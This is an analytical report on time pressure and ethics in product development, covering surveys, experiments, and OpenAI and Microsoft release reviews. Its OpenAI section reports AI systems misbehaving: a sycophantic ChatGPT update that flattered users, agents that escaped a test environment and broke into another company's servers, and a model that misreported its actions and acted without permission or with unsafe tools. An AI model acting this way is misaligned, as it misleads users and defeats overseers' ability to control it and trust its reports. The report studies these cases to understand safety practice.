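One explanation is that people on fast projects saw time being spent on other things. A founder who is sure what customers want can skip testing to launch in March, even if launching in May would do no harm. Designers on that project would say too little time went into testing, but they might not say they lacked time. Accounts in two papers describe product decisions without mentioning a deadline. In Moving Fast and Breaking Things, a consultant described startup founders who based every decision on their own preferences and validated nothing.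 In Sidestepping Responsibility, a participant recalled colleagues who wanted the product to fit the company's sales goals and got their way.

Other stories do involve time pressure. A freelancer behind Single-Minded Arrogance had worked for product owners who wanted a complete product within a month, with almost no research or testing. Slow projects can also run out of time, for example when a team spends three months arguing about what to build.

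This reading depends on the labels "fast" and "slow", which Gorichanaz applied after seeing the results. Nobody measured how fast the projects went. One participant behind Competing Visions, a pattern labelled slow, described a "knee-jerk" redesign in response to fraud, which seems fairly quick. Gorichanaz concedes that the statistics support the division into fast and slow only roughly. For example, Single-Minded Arrogance correlates almost as closely with Competing Visions as with Sidestepping Responsibility, although of the two only Sidestepping Responsibility shares its pace.

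The study also had only 14 participants, and three of them did not define any pattern. Methodological guidance calls for at least two people to define a pattern, but only one person defined Pragmatically Getting By. Without that pattern, Competing Visions is the only slow one left, so the comparison between fast and slow projects depends on how just three people arranged their cards.

Gorichanaz sent 180 invitations and got those 14 responses, a rate of 8 per cent. The low rate matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because Q methodology is meant to find different points of view and cannot show how common each one is. But the study could have missed a point of view, because the designers most likely to put "lack of time" at +3 are the least likely to spare 19 minutes for a sorting task.

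The study is less informative about inclusive design because none of the 39 cards mentions disabled people. The closest card, "missing an important stakeholder group during research", scored 2 in Moving Fast and Breaking Things and −2 in Pragmatically Getting By. This is consistent with hurried teams forgetting people, though it again compares two participants with one.

### Employers that put deadlines first

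*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey that asked more directly about deadlines. Its 217 respondents worked in software and were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over a third were developers, and the rest included data scientists, testers and project managers. About a third lived in Africa, partly because the researchers deliberately recruited more women and more people from the global south in a second round. The sample is therefore much less American than those in most research on this subject.

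The researchers asked respondents which factor their employer considered most when developing new features. Of the 180 who answered, 103 chose high quality standards, 30 user satisfaction, 25 investors' expectations and 22 deadlines for market release. They were then asked how this priority affected the way teams treated ethical issues. Of the 22 people whose employers put deadlines first, 14 (64 per cent) said it interfered, as did 14 of the 25 (56 per cent) whose employers put investors' expectations first.

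Olson and colleagues conclude that teams which prioritise quality handle ethical issues better than teams which prioritise deadlines or investors, and suggest that slower development could help. The survey offers some support for this, but it compared individual respondents, nearly all presumably from different teams, and nobody checked their products. A respondent fed up with an employer may report both that it cares only about deadlines and that it behaves badly.

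The wording of the answer options also favoured quality. The questionnaire gave performance, safety and accessibility as examples of high quality standards, so respondents who chose that option were partly saying that their employer put safety and accessibility first. It would be odd for them to then report that this priority interfered with ethics.

The smaller groups have so few people that the true rate of interference could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 83 per cent where deadlines come first, and from 35 to 76 per cent where investors do, so the survey can't show which is worse. Comparing them may not even make sense, because a company often sets a release date to please its investors.

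The published significance tests also need caution, and the raw counts are a safer guide. The paper gives the same test statistic, 3.59, for two different questions comparing deadlines and quality, but reports a probability of 0.08 for one and below 0.01 for the other. A statistic of 3.59 should give a probability well below 0.01, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Of 164 coded comments from respondents, 19 concerned accessibility. Two people said their employers had put accessibility behind faster development, one blamed the budget, and two said accessibility features were an afterthought. In the same questionnaire, 30 of the 121 people who had reported ethical issues in their employer's software said they could rarely or never intervene, so a longer schedule would be of limited use to them.

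### What time pressure does to software

Software engineers have studied time pressure for much longer than ethics researchers have, and with better measurements. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) examined 5,414 search results and kept 102 papers. Among the papers that measured results in companies or experiments and tested them statistically, seven found that time pressure made work more efficient, two found that it helped up to a point and then did harm, and two found that it made work less efficient. Quality fell in nine papers and rose in three, but two of those three had results that could easily have been due to chance.

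An experiment on software testing may help explain why both things happen. Students who tested a program under time pressure found fewer faults than students with more time, but more faults per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find about as many faults as unhurried ones with 59 per cent less effort. People under mild pressure seem to skip the least productive part of the work. This benefits a company as long as the skipped part doesn't matter much to anyone.

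Pressure did not help with every task. In an experiment on writing database queries, a shorter time limit did not make people any faster, and they produced fewer correct answers. The researchers thought participants had no way to speed up. Finding and interviewing blind customers may be similar, since a researcher in a hurry can't make people reply sooner.

Many of these results come from real software projects, so they apply to product teams better than most laboratory findings do. They are less relevant to ethics, because the company studies usually measured quality by defect counts or client satisfaction. For example, missing captions in a video app would not count as a defect if the requirements didn't include them, and a client who can hear may be satisfied with the app.

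In one of the company studies, at a telecoms company, time pressure was the recorded root cause of 40 per cent of all defects. It accounted for 70 per cent of faults in algorithms, where the program works something out wrongly or inefficiently, but only 17 per cent of cases where a required function was missing or wrong. Missing captions would belong in that last group. The study covers a single company in a different business, but it is a reason to doubt that time pressure explains omissions as well as it explains mistakes.

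Other papers in the review are closer to inclusive design. In a case study from the 1990s, a company tried to involve users in developing its software. As time pressure grew, the developers lost contact with the users and stopped drawing on their knowledge, which led to wasted effort. The developers later thought that more realistic deadlines and better management would have helped. This is fairly direct evidence that time pressure can shut users out even when a company has decided to include them. In a survey, developers who felt severe time pressure took a more favourable view of unethically copying code from the internet, though the survey measured attitudes, not behaviour.

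*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017), an earlier review, covers two more cases. When the Firefox web browser moved to rapid releases, the total number of bugs did not rise, but the number of the most serious bugs did. An overall figure can therefore hide harm to a few users. A questionnaire study of auditors in Ireland and the United States linked time pressure to less ethical decisions. It also found that social pressure from colleagues affected ethical behaviour more than pressure from managers did. If designers are similar, a later deadline may achieve little in a team whose members dismiss accessibility.

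### Where the pressure comes from

Time pressure has causes of its own. In their larger review, Kuutila and colleagues trace much of it to poor estimates, often because a company has no records of how long similar work took. Managers at one internet startup, which a researcher followed for 19 months, deliberately created a sense of emergency to speed up decisions. This helped the company grow at first. Later, its decision-makers ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important than deciding well, and the company went bankrupt. At another company, engineers admitted that when managers asked how long a task would take, they tried to guess what the managers wanted to hear.

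In cases like these, managers set the deadlines themselves. Extending one deadline would help the team working to it, but the same managers would set the next one.

A more promising result comes from a large software company that added buffer periods to its schedules. After several weeks of normal development, teams stopped coding and had unallocated time to review their work and deal with surprises. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates, which weakens the common objection that any pause delays the launch. The review contains no information on whether anyone used a buffer to fix an ethical or accessibility problem.

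Opinions about time pressure also depend on who is asked. In one study of efforts to improve how companies develop software, entry-level staff named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, while senior managers gave it less importance. The managers may have been out of touch, or they may have thought the problem was how people chose to use their time. Most of the interview studies of ethics and accessibility drew on designers, specialists and ethics staff, who seldom set the schedule. A researcher who interviewed only executives would probably hear less about deadlines, but would not necessarily get a more accurate account.

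### Seminary students in a hurry

The best-known experiment on hurry and ethics comes from outside the software industry. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk and walked to another building to record it. Some were to speak about careers for seminary students, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and another religious official pass by an injured man before a stranger stops to help.

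An assistant told some students that they were late and should hurry, some that the people next door were ready for them, and others that there would be a few minutes' wait. On the way, every student walked through an alley where a man slumped in a doorway coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the researchers and didn't know which students were in a hurry. He rated the help each student gave from 0, for failing to notice that he might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere such as the infirmary.

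Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those who believed they were late, according to Academy 4SC's *The Good Samaritan Experiment*. The topic of the talk made no significant difference to whether students helped. Wills and Van Bavel, psychologists at New York University, explain in their account of the experiment that the topic also didn't change the effect of hurry.

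These striking numbers come from a very small study. The researchers scheduled 47 students and dropped seven, four of them because they had become suspicious. A mistake in the random assignment also put too many people in the moderate group. The percentages imply groups of 8, 22 and 10, so the 10 per cent figure represents one student, and one more stopping would have doubled it.

The result for the topic is weaker still. With about 20 students speaking on each topic, a study like this would miss a real difference between helping rates of 30 and 50 per cent roughly three times in four. The parable may have helped quite a lot without the researchers being able to detect it, so the result gives companies that rely on raising awareness little reason to conclude that thinking about ethics does nothing for people in a hurry.

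It is also unclear whether the experiment isolated the effect of time pressure. The hurried students heard that people were already waiting for them, so they had an obligation to those people as well as little time. Darley and Batson thought this might explain the result, writing that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop" (quoted in the blog Right Attitudes, 2015). In a summary for Stanford University, Lyons-Padilla similarly suggests that hurry forces people to choose between helping and their other goals, and adds that people with time to spare notice more of their surroundings.

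A product team's situation resembles the students' in one respect. An engineer who keeps working on a feature instead of fixing a screen-reader fault may care about blind people but be trying to keep a promise to colleagues. Otherwise the situations are very different. The students decided alone, within seconds, about a man they could see and hear, whereas a product team decides together over several weeks, can more easily ask for extra time, and has to look for the people it might exclude. If a busy team gives up that search first, hurry could do more damage in a company than in an alley, but the experiment can't show this.

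Later research does not consistently show that hurry makes people selfish. In 2012, three researchers reported that people who had to decide quickly were more likely to cooperate than people who had to take their time. A group of laboratories repeated that study with partial success, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. About 65 per cent of participants did not keep to the time limits, and the result depended on whether the researchers counted them. The task was different from helping a stranger, so this work neither confirms nor refutes the Princeton result. The replication does show that time pressure is hard to control even in a laboratory.

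### Counting complaints in 161 studies

Researchers studying responsible AI have rarely tried to control time pressure. The review by Deng and colleagues includes 106 studies that used interviews and 28 that used surveys, but only two that used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how a fairness test gets dropped from a plan, but a practitioner who says that two more weeks would have saved the test is predicting what her colleagues would have done with the time.

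More than 120 of these studies mention low priority, and Deng and colleagues describe limited time as one of its consequences, along with too few staff and too little money. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they could have checked more deeply for bias with more time. Those practitioners already wanted to do the work and knew how, so time was probably the immediate obstacle for them, although people with other priorities set their deadlines.

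Agreement among so many studies does not rule out other causes. More than 120 of the 161 also found that practitioners lacked expertise or training. At least 81 studies must have reported both problems, so most of those that reported low priority also reported a lack of knowledge. The number of studies that mention a cause doesn't show how much of the problem it accounts for.

Lack of knowledge causes some failures that extra time would not prevent. In one study, practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

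Since 2023, the number of specialist jobs has grown, fairness toolkits that few practitioners knew before 2022 have come into daily use, and companies have set up responsible AI committees. If missing tools and job titles had been the main obstacle, complaints that the work is given low priority should have faded, but they continue in studies from 2024 and 2025. This suggests that companies' priorities are the larger obstacle, but the evidence is not decisive because generative AI arrived in the same years and made the work harder.

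### An experiment that could separate time from priority

A company with many product teams could test whether time pressure is the cause by varying time and priority separately. It would divide its teams at random into four groups. The first would carry on as usual. The second would get two extra weeks before launch. The third would keep its usual schedule but get a new target, the share of disabled testers who can complete the product's main task. This target would count as much towards the product manager's bonus as revenue does. The fourth would get both the extra weeks and the target.

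At launch, disabled testers try to use each product without knowing which group its team was in. The table shows invented results for the percentage of teams whose product passes.

| Group | If time is the obstacle | If priority is the obstacle | If teams need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two extra weeks | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| New target | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Extra weeks and new target | 60 | 60 | 60 |

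Teams must get the extra weeks without instructions on how to use them. If managers reserve the weeks for accessibility, they also raise its priority, and researchers could not tell whether the added time or the higher priority caused a good result. The researchers should also record what teams do with the weeks, since on the backlog arithmetic described earlier, a team would spend them on the next feature.

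The experiment would need about 186 teams, 93 with extra time and 93 without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 30 to 50 per cent. Researchers could use the same teams to test the target, but they would need more to find out whether time and priority work only in combination. Few companies have that many comparable teams, and those that do would have to stop managers from sharing information between groups. They would also have to meet their legal duties to disabled customers in all four groups, which limits how poorly they could let the "no change" group perform.

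Accidental delays would be easier to study. For example, a supplier's fault might delay a nearly finished product by two weeks when its team already has a list of accessibility problems to fix. Researchers could check the company's records to see whether the team worked on that list or started on the next feature. Badly run projects probably have more delays, so the delays would not be random, and some teams would be busy dealing with the supplier. But most software companies already record what their engineers work on each day, so a company could examine its last 50 delays without postponing any launches.

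## OpenAI's release decisions from 2024 to 2026

Companies rarely explain why they launched a product or stopped a launch, so outsiders can seldom compare the two decisions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a partial exception. Between 2024 and 2026 it released one model after a single week of testing, withdrew an update that some of its testers had doubts about, and cancelled another model shortly before its planned launch. Most of the people who have described these decisions had a stake in how the decisions were perceived.

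### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing new models for catastrophic risks. The company defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Testers rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

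According to a July 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date and testers compressed their work into one week to meet it, despite complaints from employees. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three anonymous sources. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

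A representative of the team that ran the tests agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to finish them, because his team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody quoted in the report identified a catastrophic danger that the testers missed.

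The representative also described a "fallback plan". If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A bad result could therefore change which version the company released, but not necessarily the release date. This gave the testers more influence than the applied scientist whose findings could not affect a launch three months away. But the plan depended on somebody noticing a bad result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

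### From six months to a few days

A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time much further. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the report, says testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), and some of them attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

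OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is reasonable for automated tests, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and testers can reuse much of what they prepared for the previous model. It is harder to speed up the work of experts looking for new kinds of misuse.

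The report's other complaints are more informative than the number of days. OpenAI had promised to test whether people could misuse its models, for example to develop biological weapons. These tests required outside experts and extra training of the model, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. Testers had also worked on unfinished versions. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions were nearly identical to the finished ones. If the first complaint is right, OpenAI left out part of the testing, and faster computers would not justify that omission.

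### The update that flattered its users

In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

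An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval, which starts at zero. With either change alone, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6, so an engineer testing that change would see nothing wrong. With both, approval counts for 40 per cent of the total and the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4.

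Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The company judged these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had just used the same kind of data to train the model, so the model had learned to win approval and was likely to be rated well.

As with Firefox's bug counts, an overall figure can hide harm to a few users. Suppose the update harmed 2 per cent of users, all of whom disliked it, while 60 per cent of the rest preferred it to the old version. Nearly 59 per cent of all users would still have preferred the update. In reality, some of the people most at risk, such as those in emotional distress, may have liked it a great deal.

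OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to finding the fault. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

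The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had seen a problem, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault fixed within days could reach many of them.

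OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. Previously, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

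OpenAI did not mention a deadline in its explanation. More time might have helped the expert testers work out what was bothering them, but another two weeks of the same automated tests and user ratings would probably have produced the same good results. Giving the testers' judgement more weight would have helped more than extra time. OpenAI has some reason to prefer this explanation to admitting that it rushed, but the details are embarrassing enough to the company to make the explanation fairly credible.

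### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches how people use it, and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. The argument for this approach, like the argument for a minimum viable product, is that real use reveals problems testers would not have predicted.

The sycophancy episode supports both sides of the argument. Three days of real use revealed a problem that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could undo the update. OpenAI concluded that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. But its testers had doubts about the update, and by following up on them OpenAI might have found this problem before the public used it.

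David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, thinks its approach of iterative deployment has become too dangerous. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) summarises his Atlantic essay, in which he called for safeguards more like those of aviation and nuclear power. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", which he says grow as the systems become more capable.

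If each of 12 launches had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46 per cent. That risk would be tolerable if every failure were like the sycophantic update, but Robinson is concerned about models that act on their own and may do damage before anyone can withdraw them. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay, includes his example of a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, which someone stopped by hand two and a half hours later.

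He blamed speed directly, writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. But delaying releases would not be enough to bring about the remedies he proposed. According to 华尔街见闻, he had never met a colleague with practical experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He wanted AI companies to learn from those industries. He also wanted new science to establish that a model will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds a much stronger one. He thought staff were too rushed to consider large changes, so pressure for those changes would have to come from outside.

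A spokesperson answered that OpenAI makes sure its models don't become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI had done both in the weeks before Robinson's essay.

### Delaying one model and cancelling the next

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had left a test environment and broken into another company's servers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened its protections. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

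OpenAI released Astra later that month after a series of tests. In one, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI reported that Astra was also better at respecting security restrictions and staying within its authorised tasks. The company released the model even though its written reasoning, which people use to check what a model is planning, had become harder to monitor, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains.

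The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not get past internal testing. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned an October launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. Jain said it also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

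Some of the model's faults were closely tied to its strengths. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it could complete more difficult tasks without human help and that Jain said it had become more persistent. Users want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle, but not to break rules. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark also quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Beaumont described the decision as a delay, whereas Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on later models instead.

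By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a good marketing opportunity, because it could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. But Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two more models the week before. Customers already had something new to use, so the cancellation probably harmed OpenAI less than cancelling GPT-4o would have in 2024.

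Researchers outside the company welcomed the decision, with reservations. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it odd that anyone would debate whether to release it. He also said that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that information, people outside OpenAI cannot tell whether the product it stopped was dangerous.

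### Two chief executives ask for a slowdown

NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for AI companies to develop their systems more slowly. According to Beaumont, Altman warned that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. A joint appeal makes sense given the earlier calculation for two competing companies, in which a careful company loses business unless its competitor is careful too.

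An appeal is easy to make, however, and OpenAI released two more models within about two weeks. The releases weren't necessarily hypocritical, since a company can sell what it has already built while slowing work on what comes next. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models in the second half of September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would learn more from the length of that pause than from the appeal.

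Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and that governments should set enforceable limits. His objection applies to any promise that a company can withdraw when business improves. It is less persuasive about the cancelled launch, which was a real change, though voluntary.

### Three dismissals

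In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

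The three disputed this in a public letter and in separate posts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the July break-in. He said the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and answered that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

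Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason for firing her, which was that she had opened an executive's email, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons for the dismissals and did not link them to METR or the break-in.

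An outsider cannot settle this. A company that tests dangerous models has good reason to be strict about confidential information, because a careless message about a security weakness could help an attacker, and it can't easily publish the evidence. But the same secrecy would protect a company that wanted to get rid of critics. Each of the three also gave an explanation that OpenAI could in principle have answered.

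The dismissals could affect future launches even if they were justified. The letter expressed concern that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that the company might use the case to limit what outside evaluators could see. An expert tester who vaguely senses that something is wrong with a model, like those of April 2025, needs some confidence to say so. She may keep quiet if she thinks that three colleagues lost their jobs for being difficult, whether or not that was the reason. None of this involves a release date, so it is poor evidence about time pressure, but it is relevant to whether safety staff can use the time they have.

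### Why one model stopped and the others did not

| Release | Concern before launch | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Only a week for testing | No alarming result reported | Released |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour "felt" slightly off | Testers' impressions, against good scores | Released, then withdrawn |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ability to exploit security flaws | Better scores for refusing misuse and staying within limits | Delayed, then released |
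| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Deception and acting without permission | Worse scores than its predecessor | Stopped |

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating, but the model had good test results, and the company put it on sale after adding safeguards. The severity of the possible harm therefore does not explain the pattern in OpenAI's release decisions, though it probably explains why the company delayed this model and examined it so closely.

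Differences in measurement fit the cases better. GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse than a model OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, a result that is hard for an enthusiastic product manager to dismiss. In April 2025, the scores were good and testers had only a feeling that something was wrong. The rules OpenAI adopted after that failure may also have mattered. They made deception a reason to block a launch, and deception was one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The connection is plausible but unproven, since the company had many other reasons for caution by then.

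Outside scrutiny was one factor. METR had published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been awkward that week. Scrutiny did not stop every release, since GPT-6 Astra came out the same month, but it may have raised the standard that a model had to meet.

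Authority is the hardest factor to judge. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and the head of safety systems explained the decision, but it is unclear whether she could have made it alone. According to 华尔街见闻, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has the final say on safety decisions. In 2025 the expert testers could only advise. If the committee already had the final say then, it helped them little, because nobody seems to have thought that a model's slightly odd personality needed the board's attention.

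Four releases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since the only cancelled model scored badly, worried the public and had a recent replacement. A model that failed its tests when OpenAI had nothing else to sell would be more revealing.

### Thresholds that leave out inclusive design

OpenAI also decides what its thresholds cover and can change them. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. By 2026 it could release a model rated "Critical", two levels above the limit for release in 2024. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the earlier one took safeguards into account and the later one described the model's underlying abilities.

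Catastrophic-risk thresholds rarely cover inclusive design. A version of ChatGPT that a blind person could not operate, or that gave worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect, could pass every test for catastrophic risk because it would not cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has had a separate team for harms such as racial bias. After the sycophantic update, it also admitted that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people "across every culture and context", but such an admission does not block a launch.

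The rule that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would be fairly easy to adapt to accessibility. A company could refuse to release any version on which screen-reader users complete fewer tasks than on the previous one. It would have to recruit enough of those users to measure the difference, and treat a drop in their results as seriously as deceptive behavior by a model.

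## Ethics review as a condition of launch at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft, Google and Meta have each required products to go through an ethics or risk review before release. This should help with the backlog problem described earlier, because a fix required for launch no longer has to be ranked above the next feature to get done. But it helps only if reviewers see the product while there is still time to change it and the company can't easily launch over their objections.

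### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which turns the company's AI principles into tasks for product teams. While a team is still deciding what to build, it must write an impact assessment describing how the system could affect people, organisations and society. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, whenever it adds a new use, and before each new stage of release.

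Early approval addresses the complaint of ethics staff elsewhere that teams consult them when a product is nearly finished. The rules for the end of a project are less strict. Teams set their own release criteria, such as the lowest acceptable accuracy for any demographic group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. If a system misses its fairness criteria, the team must reconsider the design, document any justifiable reasons for the remaining differences, and tell customers which groups may get worse service. If it misses some other goals, the team must work out a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap "until it can be closed". These requirements don't set a deadline for closing the gap or require the launch to wait.

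Suppose a team sets a maximum difference of two percentage points between groups, then finds that its face-matching model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of light-skinned people and 6 per cent of dark-skinned people. Under these rules, the team could apparently still launch after reconsidering the design and publishing the difference. A business buying the software might read about the difference, but the people it wrongly rejects probably never would.

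Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rewritten Standard that separates requirements that apply to every AI system from those that apply only in particular situations, such as emotional conversations with a chatbot. The current rules may be stricter or looser than the previous ones.

### Reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft requires a further review by its Office of Responsible AI for products whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The payments company's selfie check might need this review because it can stop someone from opening an account, but a video app without captions probably wouldn't.

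Microsoft has refused some projects after these reviews. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* uses a police request for face recognition as a training example. An employee submitted the request through a central system, and a "Responsible AI Champ", who helps with reviews in one part of the company, gathered the facts and looked for similar past cases. Cases without a precedent go to a working group of experts. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft says it has declined to build certain applications, including one for the police in California. However, turning away one customer is much easier than stopping a product that the chief executive has promised to investors.

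From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten of the latter every working day. Nearly a quarter of all sensitive-use cases submitted since 2019 arrived in that year. To handle this volume, the company has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then sends them the requirements that apply.

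In its account of these reviews, Microsoft does not state how many launches it refused, delayed or exempted. The totals therefore show how much reviewing was done but not how often it changed anything. The case studies are more informative, although the company chose them. Before the release of an image generator called MAI-Image-1, testers noticed that it could add children to pictures when the prompt did not mention them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made its filters stricter and accepted that this would make the product slightly less useful by blocking some harmless pictures.

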